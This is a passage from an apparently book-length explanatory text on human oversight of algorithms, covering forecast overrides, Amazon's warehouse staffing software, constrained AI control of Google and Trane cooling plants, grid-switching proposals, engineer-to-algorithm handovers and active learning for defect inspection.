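Overrides of forecasts are easier to judge, because the company can keep the original figure and compare both figures with actual demand, as long as it didn't run out of stock. Many companies start with a simple statistical forecast, which demand planners then adjust. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports that the statistical method is commonly univariate, meaning that it uses only the past values of the series it predicts. Such a method can't account for a promotion planned for next month, so planners have useful information to add.

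How well they fill it was the subject of Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, which covered more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, adjustments improved accuracy on average. The results varied by size and direction:

| Type of adjustment | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relatively large | Tended to bring larger average improvements |
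| Small | Often made the forecast worse |
| Downward | Much more likely to help than upward |
| Upward | Went in the wrong direction more often |

An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the original error. Suppose the software forecasts 100 and demand turns out to be 110. Raising the forecast to 115 halves the error, raising it to 120 leaves the error unchanged, and raising it to 130 doubles it. Small adjustments rarely overshoot this far, so those that increase the error probably go in the wrong direction. Planners may make small adjustments out of habit, to show that they have looked at the forecast. A large adjustment needs more justification, and a planner who makes one is more likely to know of a specific event that will affect demand.

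Fildes and colleagues interpret the upward errors as a general bias towards optimism. Some planners may instead raise a forecast deliberately because they fear running out of stock, as in the sun-cream example. That may be reasonable for an order but is risky in a forecast, because the stock system can add its own safety margin. If the planner raises the figure from 100 to 118 and the system then adds a margin of 18, the shop gets 136 bottles.

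In this observational study, planners chose which forecasts to adjust, and they may have picked products where they had something to contribute. The results therefore don't show how accurate planners would be if a company required them to review every product.

### Averaging with the algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, offer a possible explanation for these mixed results. They suggest that people with useful information don't make better use of it because they tend to average their own estimates with the algorithm's, giving each a nearly constant weight whether or not they know anything special about the case. They call this habit naive advice weighting.

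If the weight on her own estimate is w, then

plan = (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast + w × her own estimate.

For example, a planner might always give her own estimate a weight of w = 0.3 and the algorithm's forecast a weight of 0.7. If the algorithm forecasts demand of 100 but she knows that a promotion will raise it to 130, she plans for 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 130 = 109 units and falls 21 short. On another day the forecast is again 100, and she has a groundless hunch that demand will be 120. She plans for 106, demand is 100, and six units are left over. No constant weight would have been right on both days, because her estimate should have had a weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

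The frequency of each case matters too. Suppose that out of ten products, two have promotions like this and eight attract hunches. The algorithm alone misses by 30 units on each promotion, 60 in all. The planner misses by 42 on the promotions and 48 on the rest, a total of 90. She has made the plans worse overall despite knowing something valuable. (If the cost of an error rises with its square, she still beats the algorithm, because she has made the two largest errors smaller.)

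In their first experiment, held online, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants showed the expected bias, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. Experienced planners might be better at telling a fact from a hunch, but an online experiment can't establish whether they are.

When two people make independent guesses of similar quality, the average is usually more accurate than a typical single guess because some of their errors cancel out. Averaging fails here because a known promotion is a fact and needs no averaging. It can also fail because the planner and the algorithm often rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. The effect of AI assistance in the model depends on how much the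 AI adds to what the person already knows, and on how well she combines the two. People who neglect the overlap count the same evidence twice. For example, if strong sales last week have already led the algorithm to raise its forecast from 100 to 110, a planner who adds another 10 because she remembers those sales is counting them twice.

### Asking for the missing fact

Asking planners for the missing fact instead of a new number is one way to stop them from averaging or from changing the forecast on a hunch. For example, if the software forecasts 100 units, a planner enters "promotion, week 23", and the software estimates from past promotions that this one will add 30. If there are no comparable promotions, she enters the effect she expects, "plus 30", and the software adds it to the forecast.

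Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which information the algorithm uses, which they call feature transparency, reduced prediction error by 25 per cent, even when the algorithm's inner workings stayed hidden. In another experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the forecast. This reduced error by 34 per cent. A list of inputs is easy to display, and it also helps planners avoid double counting because they can see, for example, that the forecast already includes last week's sales.

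The table applies some of the possible designs to the ten products. It assumes that the software estimates the effect of the promotion correctly.

| Design | Plan with promotion (demand 130) | Plan with hunch (demand 100) | Total error, two promotions and eight hunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Free overrides, weight 0.3 | 109 | 106 | 90 |
| Same, with changes limited to 5 units | 105 | 105 | 90 |
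| Planner enters only facts | 130 | 100 | 0 |

In practice the last row would not be zero, because no form can list every relevant fact and sales staff may enter promotions they only hope will happen. But a manager can check afterwards whether a promotion took place, whereas she can't verify a feeling.

Software can also show planners where their judgement is most needed. Forecasts are least reliable for outliers, cases unlike the data the algorithm was trained on. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested messages intended to help people handle these cases. A planner might see a warning beside a new product in an unusual size and an endorsement beside an ordinary one. Using both kinds of message together reduced the distance between participants' predictions and the best possible prediction by 49 per cent. The method depends on the software detecting that a case is unusual, which it can't do when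 the unusual fact is missing from its data, as with the sun cream forecast on the day the neighbouring shop closes.

### Limits on the size of changes

A limit such as "no more than 5 per cent either way" is easy to program and prevents wild changes to the plan. But Fildes and colleagues found that large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, so a tight limit may block the most useful overrides and let harmful ones through. In the table, the limit saves one unit on each hunch and loses four on each promotion, and the total savings and losses are equal. The limit would be much worse for a planner who had learned to use her information fully and wanted 130.

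Limits are also dangerous when the algorithm has made a gross error. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe how automated pricing set thousands of products at 1p and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A manager allowed to change a price by at most 10 per cent could have raised it only to 1.1p. Any limit therefore needs an exception that lets someone hold the plan and refer it to a colleague with more authority.

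The best argument for limiting changes comes from research on whether people use algorithms at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference. In one experiment on predicting students' test percentiles, about 70 per cent chose the algorithm whether they could move its forecasts by 2, 5 or 10 points, compared with just under half when they could not change them.

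A small amount of control may therefore be enough for planners to accept an algorithm, and keeping it small limits the damage from hunches. However, the participants were free to reject the algorithm, whereas a company can require its planners to use one, so the finding applies most clearly to software that staff can ignore. Acceptance also does not show that the limit is large enough. A planner who is content with a 2 per cent limit on changes may still know of a promotion that calls for a 30 per cent change.

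A company could instead set a minimum size for changes, so that the software ignored any of less than, say, 10 per cent. Planners would then have to decide whether they knew enough to justify a larger change. This would fit the pattern that Fildes and colleagues found, although planners might inflate small changes to pass the threshold.

### Reasons and predictions

Many planning systems could prompt users to choose a reason for each override from a list, with options such as a promotion, a lost customer or a late delivery. None of the field studies described here tested this, so the case for it is mostly inference. Requiring a reason makes an override slightly more work, which probably discourages habitual small changes more than large ones. It also lets the company compare results by reason. If overrides marked "promotion" reduce error and those marked "customer feedback" increase it, a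 manager knows which to question. The record may later serve as training data.

Planners in a hurry may just click the first reason listed for changing a plan, much as an overworked approver clicks "approve". Explaining 200 changes a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. A company could ask for reasons only when a change is expensive, and check a sample of those reasons against what happened.

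The best evidence on predicting which overrides will help comes from Zalando, a European online retailer whose algorithms price most products while managers monitor them and can intervene. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied these interventions in two field experiments and found that some improved commercial performance and others harmed it. They could also use algorithmic tools to predict which interventions were likely to do badly. One experiment, on about 32,000 products in 12 countries, tested blocking those interventions and allowing the rest.

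At Alibaba, Sun and colleagues predicted where workers would depart from the plan and changed the plan to suit them, without having to establish who was right. The Zalando system instead predicts the quality of the manager's decision, so it needs a record of past interventions and their results. It will work best for common kinds of intervention. If a stock planner overrides the plan because she has just learned of a fire at a supplier, the system may block the override because she has made few like it before. She would need a way to appeal, and the company would have to let some doubtful overrides through at random to check whether the system's predictions were still correct.

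### Staffing software in Amazon's warehouses

Another option is to remove the power to override altogether, which Amazon has apparently considered for warehouse staffing. The evidence comes from internal documents and chat messages that Business Insider obtained, and other outlets summarised its report in July and August 2026. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, Amazon planned to extend its software to dozens of sites in North America and estimated that this would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One program calculates how many workers are needed, and another recommends moving them between areas.

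Some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the automation off. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports their complaints that the software withdrew workers after brief dips in volume that might reverse within minutes, took people away from critical areas, and left others idle while different systems synchronised. One manager objected that it didn't distinguish between a tall, strong worker and a small woman of 67 when assigning people to chase parcels. The Greek site newmoney reports in *Amazon* that when another manager asked to turn off enforcement of the recommendations, a product manager agreed within minutes.

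These complaints describe private information, and some also describe a poor objective. But managers also had their own interests, and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that they distrusted recommendations that seemed to threaten their area's productivity by leaving it short of employees. A manager who keeps two spare workers may correctly expect a rush, or may be protecting her own figures at the expense of the next area. Workers might take a different view of such changes, since UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people thought work was assigned more fairly when an algorithm seemed to be in charge.

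According to Amazon's documents, recommendations were not enough, nobody could meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions, and enforcement was the goal for 2026. Amazon disputes the report's premise. A spokesperson said the company was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document. All four accounts rest on the same report, and none includes figures on how often managers overrode the software or whether the warehouses did better as a result.

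The argument about measurement is partly right, because if managers change most of the plans, the company can't see how the originals would have worked. But measuring this doesn't require every warehouse to follow the software's recommendations all the time. Amazon could enforce them on randomly chosen shifts and allow overrides on the others, with an emergency exception for both. Comparing throughput and labour costs across the two groups of shifts would help evaluate both the algorithm and the managers.

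Strict enforcement can also make the data worse. According to IT之家, Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses overstaffed, exploited loopholes and altered time records by hand to conceal hours. If managers can keep extra workers openly and record why, the company has an accurate count of its staff and the software doesn't plan the next shift from false figures.

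## Automatic control within limits that people set

A warehouse manager can read a staffing recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, but a cooling system that updates its settings every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve one by one. People instead supervise such a system by setting constraints in advance, choosing when the algorithm may start, watching its results and taking back control if something goes wrong. This is known as human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop oversight.

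### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators reviewed each recommendation and carried out the ones they accepted. DeepMind reported that its AI reduced the cooling bill by 40 per cent. Two years later, Google gave the algorithm control of the cooling at several data centres (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2018).

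Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the software's recommendations had taught data centre operators some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether the software could carry them out itself.

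The new system repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The software discards actions in which it has little confidence and those that would break the operators' safety constraints. It then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use.
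4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of constraints before applying it.

The last check runs locally, so an error in the cloud software can't by itself push the equipment past the local limits. Neither check protects against a danger that nobody wrote down.

If the AI breaks a constraint anyway, the system gradually switches to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time. The site's older rule-based controller then takes over, so they don't have to run the pumps by hand. They only have to recognise that the AI should stop, which is much easier than the manual takeovers that worried Bainbridge.

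Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao report that, compared with the period before AI control, cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the 30 per cent. The 30 and 40 per cent figures are both Google's own and may rest on different baselines, so the gap between them is not good evidence that direct control reduced savings.

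### Writing limits for two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project and shows in much more detail what supervising such a system involves. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, ran live trials of reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The software controlled the plants that produce cold water for air conditioning at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps, to use as little energy as possible.

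The team gave it 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the results. A constraint on a setting, such as a minimum temperature for the water leaving a chiller, is easy to enforce because the software can leave out forbidden values. Enforcing a constraint on a result requires a forecast. Suppose the water in the main supply pipe must stay at or below 45°F (7°C). Ten neural networks predict the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes, and the software adds the spread of their predictions (one standard deviation) to the average. An action with an average of 44.8°F and a spread of 0.1°F passes because the total is 44.9°F, while one with a lower average of 44.6°F but a spread of 0.6°F fails because the total is 45.2°F. This makes the software more likely to reject actions on which the networks disagree, but it gives no protection if all ten make the same mistake.

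The limits were hard to write. A facility manager can easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but the managers in these trials had never had to list every such situation beforehand in mathematical form. Some of their constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. These conflicts were easy to notice because the software then returned control to the older rules.

Limits that were merely too tight caused no such interruption. The team found them by regularly comparing the AI's decisions with those of the older controller, which had sometimes taken actions that the AI preferred but was not allowed to take. Trane then helped to relax the limits. Without this comparison, nobody would have had a reason to check them, and the building would have kept missing out on savings.

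Sensors also caused problems. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, and the AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the pipe. This was an improvement, as Luo and colleagues say, but if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would deliver water 2°F above the limit until the AI adapted. Sensor readings did jump after a recalibration during the project, although Luo and colleagues don't report that this caused a violation. Maintenance staff should therefore tell whoever supervises the AI before they adjust a sensor.

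### Deciding when the algorithm may start

Early versions of the model had a worse fault. They predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather and did not use the settings that the model was supposed to choose. The older controller had nearly always used the same settings, so its records contained very little information about the effects of other settings. The predictions still looked accurate because the recorded settings hardly varied.

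The engineers therefore wrote tests based on what they knew about the equipment. For example, running two chillers when the building needs little cooling uses more energy than running one, so the model's predicted energy use should rise when a second chiller is added to the input. They combined many such tests into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new version. They also restricted the inputs and trained the model only on data from when the AI was in control, although there was about ten times as much data from the older controller.

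Even after the AI passed the tests, the settings it sent to the building had no effect until an operator at Trane flipped a switch. Either Google or Trane could stop the AI if uncomfortable with its decisions, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume. Stopping was deliberately made easier than starting, which is sensible when an unnecessary stop only wastes some energy.

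### How good is the evidence for the savings?

Each trial lasted three months. The AI and the older controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The team dropped data from the first two hours after each change of controller, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building, and it kept within its limits about as often as the older controller.

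This is a much better test than Google's comparison with its own past. Luo and colleagues think that the saving would be larger in an average building, because Trane had tuned the older controller before the trials. But the saving could also be smaller, because both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved more in cool weather and at low demand. When it is hot, the equipment runs close to full capacity, which leaves less to optimise.

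The savings also grew during the trials, while the team repaired software, cleaned data and adjusted constraints. Luo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one change. The savings of 9 and 13 per cent therefore came from an algorithm maintained by a team of specialists, and a building using the algorithm without that team might well save less.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes two other systems that use similar methods. One is for the network sites of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company. The other trained on a simulated copy of a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe, then took over the building's heating and cooling in 2020. These examples show that the methods are used more widely, but they don't verify the savings at Google or in Trane's buildings.

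*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an outside assessment, accepts the two building trials as evidence but describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. It doesn't dispute that energy use fell in Google's data centres, but it won't count them as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning without a public primary source that establishes the type of controller. Luo and colleagues say that their algorithm resembles the one in the data centres, while *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system that learned within hours to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor. It matters more to a prospective buyer that the developers measured all the savings reported here. An outside auditor could check them fairly cheaply by repeating the alternate-day comparison.

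### Engineers who start and algorithms that finish

In product development, a person may do the early work and then let the algorithm take over. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at the equipment maker Lam Research studied this approach in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. They looked at plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas cuts tiny holes in the film on a silicon wafer. An engineer must find a recipe of pressure, power, gas flows and temperature that gives the holes the right shape. Because each real experiment costs more than $1,000, the researchers simulated the process and turned it into a game.

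Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost a further $1,000. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003 per cent chance of success. The human players were three process engineers with more than seven years' experience, three with less than one year's, and three people with no relevant experience. Three algorithms played 100 times each.

| Who chose the recipes | Result |
|---|---|
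| Best engineer alone | Reached the target for $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | Beat $105,000 in 13 of 300 attempts |
| Engineer, then algorithm, with the earliest handover | Beat $105,000 in 20 to 43 per cent of attempts, depending on the algorithm |
| Engineer, then best algorithm, with the best handover | Median cost of $52,000 |

The researchers stopped most of the algorithms' attempts when the cost reached $105,000, but they let one continue to $739,000. In the attempts that combined engineer and algorithm, they gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to one of five handover points, after which the engineer made no further decisions.

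The timing of the handover made a large difference to cost. With an early handover, the algorithm had too little data and wasted experiments on hopeless recipes. When the handover came later than the third of the five points, costs rose again because the engineer was paying for experiments that gave the algorithm little useful information. By then the hole was nearly right, and the remaining task was to meet six measurement targets at once. Engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95 per cent of their choices, which makes it easy to see what caused an improvement but is a slow way to adjust settings that affect one another.

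The engineer also limited the algorithm by narrowing the range of each setting. This alone raised a random recipe's chance of success ninetyfold, from 0.003 to 0.27 per cent. The engineer therefore contributed constraints as well as data, much as the facility managers did for the cooling plants.

The halved cost should be treated with some caution because it comes from one simulated process, and the size of the saving varied with the engineer and the algorithm. The $105,000 comes from a single attempt by the best of six engineers, while the $52,000 is the median of 100 attempts that all built on that engineer's. The researchers also knew the best handover point only afterwards, so a laboratory would have to guess it, perhaps by handing over when the engineer's progress slows.

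An engineer is probably least willing to hand over control at that point, when the target seems one more experiment away. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find it hard not to intervene after the handover, for several reasons. The algorithm changes many settings at once without explanation. It proposes one experiment at a time, while engineers prefer about four. It also tries recipes that seem to give up progress, so its results don't improve steadily as an engineer's do. The prediction is based on how the engineers and the algorithm played the game. The study didn't measure whether engineers would intervene, because nobody in the game could take back control.

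An engineer who sees three bad wafers in a row can't tell whether the algorithm is still learning or has stopped making progress, and may be tempted to intervene. One way to resist is to agree on a budget first, such as ten recipes without intervention, which would cost $20,000 at one recipe per batch. Letting the algorithm continue is acceptable because a bad wafer only costs money. The cooling software also experimented, in about 5 per cent of its decisions, or some 14 times a day. But because people were in the buildings, it could try only actions that it predicted would stay within the limits.

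### Proposals for grid operators

Electricity grid operators still have time to approve many actions individually, because they plan them hours ahead. When a line is about to carry too much power, they can pay power stations to change their output (redispatch) or open and close switches to reroute the power. Switching is nearly free, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. Operators also need these measures more and more. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) links the volatility of renewable energy to more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins.

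Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating software that proposes switching plans. The software tests tens of thousands of plans per second on a simplified model of the grid, checks the promising ones on a more exact model, and gives the planners only those that pass (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026, *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*).

German planners take about 45 minutes for this step, and Belgian planners try to finish in under 30, so Westerbeck and colleagues allowed the software 15 minutes. In a test on one of the grids, it spent seven minutes loading data, two on start-up and display, and five on the exact check, with the search running alongside. The planners need the remaining time because the software doesn't check short circuits or dynamic stability (whether the grid settles after a disturbance).

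On the other grid, 133 plans for a single moment of one past day passed the exact check. A planner with 15 minutes left would have less than seven seconds for each. The software sorts the plans by how much switching they require, so she can start with the cautious ones.

It is less clear how much such proposals improve on what planners already do. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested a different algorithm on data from German grid operators. The algorithm reduced simulated redispatch by about 7 per cent compared with no switching optimisation. The study could not compare its plans fairly with the operators' own, so it doesn't establish any saving over current practice. Operators also said that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort of, for example, coordinating with power-station staff,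 so the objective function evidently left out some of the operators' work.

Operators seem willing to use these tools. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes GridOptions as the first switching-recommendation tool that operators use in real control rooms. *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool for power grid congestion* included every end user of one such tool, and the tool scored highly on almost all measures of user experience. But high scores for trust and usability don't show that operators would catch a bad proposal.

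Grid operators also fully automate decisions that come faster. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, uses an AI tool that selects and activates control energy, the reserve power that corrects short-term imbalances. Operators regularly check the results instead of approving each activation.

### What makes taking over possible

An exit switch is useful only if there is still time to act, a safe state to switch to, and someone who can handle what follows.

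The algorithm's plan affects how long a supervisor has to respond when the software fails. The cold store described earlier chills its rooms at night and lets them warm by day. Suppose they warm by half a degree an hour when the compressors stop. If the software fails when the rooms are at −22 °C, the supervisor has eight hours before they reach the −18 °C limit. If it fails when they are at −18.5 °C, she has one hour. She has the least time late in the day, when the plan has saved the most money. If she needs two hours to notice the fault, find the cause and restart the compressors, the plant should give the optimiser a limit of −19 °C. The extra degree costs a little money every day and helps only when the software fails.

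A conveyor belt can usually be put in a safe state by stopping it. Servers overheat if their cooling stops, so Google needed a second controller that could keep the cooling running, even if it used more energy. On a grid, operators know the normal state best, with all parts connected. Westerbeck and colleagues note that switching moves the grid from this state into less secure ones. In their tests, a plan could split at most three substations and disconnect at most two lines, which also limits how much operators would have to undo.

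A fallback that never runs may fail when the plant needs it. In the building trials, the older controller ran every other day, so everyone knew it worked. A plant that installs the AI permanently could run the older controller for one day a fortnight. This would reduce a 9 per cent energy saving to about 8.4 per cent, but the plant would test its fallback and get fresh data on whether the AI still saves energy.

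Using the older controller wouldn't keep the operators in practice, because it is automatic too. If a broken sensor misleads both controllers, somebody has to run the chillers by hand, and skill at manual control fades without use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests letting grid operators enter their own remedial actions and compare these with the recommended ones. This would exercise their judgement without risk to the grid, but it would take up some of the few minutes they have for review, so it might work best on quiet days.

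There is little evidence on how well people take over from systems like these. Luo and colleagues explain when control returned to the older controller, but not how well people judged when to intervene. AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity, railways and air traffic, has defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and ways to assess operators' workload and trust. Its report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes them but gives no results from operators.

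A plant can collect some evidence of its own by switching the AI off without warning on a day with plenty of margin and timing how long staff take to bring the process under control. If a drill in the cold store took three hours instead of the expected two, the plant would need to lower the optimiser's limit from −19 to −19.5 °C.

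## How people's corrections change the model

When a supervisor changes the temperature limit in the cold store, the optimiser applies the new limit the next time it plans. Correcting a model that has learned from examples takes much longer. An operator who overrules the AI on a circuit board changes what happens to that board, but the AI will keep making the same mistake until engineers retrain it and install the new version.

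### From a verdict to a new version

Suppose the AI flags a shiny solder joint as defective, and the operator finds it sound. Her correction then goes through six steps:

1. **Recording.** The software stores the image, the AI's score, the model version, the operator's verdict and whether she saw the score first.
2. **Checking.** A second inspector or a later electrical test confirms the verdict.
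3. **Labelling.** An engineer converts the verdict into the form the model needs, which may be one word for the whole image or an outline of the defect.
4. **Retraining.** The model learns from the old and new labels together.
5. **Testing.** Engineers compare the old and new versions on images that neither saw in training.
6. **Release.** The new version runs alongside the old one without affecting any products, and then replaces it. The plant keeps the old version in case it has to go back.

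The test should use the plant's costs as well as a count of errors. A new version might avoid 20 false rejects a day but let one more defect through. It would make 19 fewer errors a day, but at the costs used earlier (500 for an escape and 20 for a false reject), it would cost the plant 100 a day more.

How much new labels help depends on how many the model already has. In a small test on Philips products, Emmanouilidis and colleagues trained a model on 200 labelled images and then added 20 more. The share of wrong answers fell from 20 to 2 per cent among images the model put in one class, and from 6 per cent to zero in the other. The test set had only about 100 images, so a handful of them account for the change. In *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products*, Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues (2021) started with about 2,800 labelled images of logos on Philips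 shavers. Adding up to 350 more brought no statistically significant improvement.

### Active learning

Many labels add little, so active learning selects which images people label. Engineers train a model on the labelled images they have and run it on the unlabelled ones. A selection rule picks a batch, a person labels it, and the engineers retrain the model. They repeat this cycle until further labels no longer improve the test results.

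The most common rule for choosing which images people label is uncertainty sampling, which picks the images where the model's most likely answer has the lowest probability. An image that the model gives a 55 per cent probability of being sound comes before one that it gives 95 per cent. An alternative is query by committee, in which engineers train several models and ask people to label the images on which the models' answers differ most.

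The most useful images for training often differ from those an inspector should review to save money. With the fallible inspector from the earlier example, reviewing an item that has a 5 per cent chance of being defective costs about 8, while the cheapest decision without a review costs 19. At 50 per cent, a review costs 52.5 and rejecting the item costs only 10. The plant should therefore reject the second item at once, although its image may well improve the model more. Someone can label that image for training the next day. The thousandth board with the same faint scratch still needs a review, but its label adds almost nothing to the training data.

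In *FuDU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules on images of nuclear fuel rods. They trained a detector on 1,000 labelled images, then fed it 2,000 more in four batches, retraining it after each one. About 295 of the 2,000 images showed defects. The detection score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector finds defects and marks their positions. The image counts come from published percentages averaged over five runs.

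| Selection rule | Images labelled | Defective images among them | Final detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 320 | 49 | 85.3 |
| Uncertainty (confidence between 0.2 and 0.8) | 270 | 187 | 88.7 |
| Committee of three models | 290 | 214 | 89.9 |
| FuDU | 308 | 293 | 96.0 |
| Label everything | 2,000 | 295 | 96.4 |

Uncertainty sampling missed over a third of the defective images, largely because a detector that overlooks a defect produces no low-confidence finding. FuDU also measures how far a new image is from typical normal and defective ones, so it can select unfamiliar images even if the detector found nothing in them. However, the researchers had all the labels in advance and tuned the rules on a pilot set, so a plant whose inspectors make labelling mistakes would probably gain less.

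Prasad and Sharma (2026), in *Hard to See, Hard to Label*, point out that active learning can easily overlook subtle defects such as hairline cracks and tiny voids. Their method prioritises images that a generative model reconstructs poorly, and it found more of the rare defects in a company's thin-film images than standard rules did.

Active learning saved much less labelling at Philips than in the fuel-rod test. Rožanec (2021), in *Streaming Machine Learning and Online Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection*, reports that it reduced labelling by almost 15 per cent on average in the worst case, with acceptable accuracy. Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection*, used 3,518 shaver images and let the software label those for which its confidence was at least 95 per cent. People had 3 to 4 per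 cent fewer images to label, and about 97 per cent of the software's labels were correct. A 99 per cent threshold saved no labelling. When people supplied all the labels, choosing the most uncertain images first gave a late-stage accuracy score of 0.869, compared with 0.861 for random order (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A plant should therefore test active learning on its own images before budgeting for savings.

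### When inspectors disagree

Active learning sends people the hardest images, which are also the ones inspectors are most likely to disagree on. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) notes that labels for tiny, faint or blurred defects are expensive and inconsistent. If one inspector calls a 2-millimetre scratch a defect and another doesn't, the model receives contradictory examples.

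Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose inspectors A and B separately judge the same 100 borderline boards:

| | B: defective | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: defective** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: sound** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 boards. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "defective" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of boards and both say "sound" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent, so chance alone would give 58 per cent agreement. Then

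kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when defects are rare. If two inspectors each reject two boards out of 100, with no board rejected by both, they agree on 96 per cent of the boards but their kappa is slightly below zero.

The usual remedy for inconsistent labels is to have two people label a sample and a third settle the disputes. At 2 per review, second verdicts on these 100 boards cost 200, and third verdicts on the 20 disputed ones cost 40. Discussing the disputed boards and writing down a limit, such as the longest acceptable scratch, may help more than a third vote because it also prevents later disputes. Kappa measures how much the inspectors agree beyond chance, so it can't detect a defect that both miss.

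One person's labels can also change during a shift. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reports that people labelled less accurately as time went on, and attributes this to fatigue. It suggests using artificial images as test defects to measure the decline.

### Items that nobody reviews

People never label most items. On the invented line with 10,000 items a day, the fallible inspector reviews 300 items, of which 15 are defective. The software passes another 9,600, of which 12 are defective, and those 12 never reach the training data as defects. Trajkova and colleagues warn that active learning can leave this gap. FuDU has a similar weakness, since an image that scores low on both of its measures has at most a 10 per cent chance of being selected.

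Random audits supply some of the missing labels, but engineers have to weight them correctly. If the plant audits 1 per cent of the passed items, each audited item has to count as 100 in training. Without these weights, the defect rate across the reviewed and audited items would be 3.8 per cent, when the true rate for the 9,900 items they represent is under 0.3 per cent. Audits take inspectors' time, and the weighting can make the model unstable. An audited defect also counts as 100, so one wrong label can distort the model considerably.

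Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), two of whom work at the tyre maker Michelin, explain in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* that cameras produce too many images to keep, so plants often store mainly those that look faulty. In simulations on public data sets, uncertainty sampling, in which people label the images with the least certain predictions, usually matched or beat random selection even when defects were rare. It became less efficient when the stored images contained a much larger share of defects than production did. Keeping a small random sample of all images would reduce this problem but take up some disk space.

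### Parts replaced before they fail

If a technician replaces a working bearing after 900 hours, the plant has what statisticians call a censored record, which shows only that the bearing would have lasted more than 900 hours.

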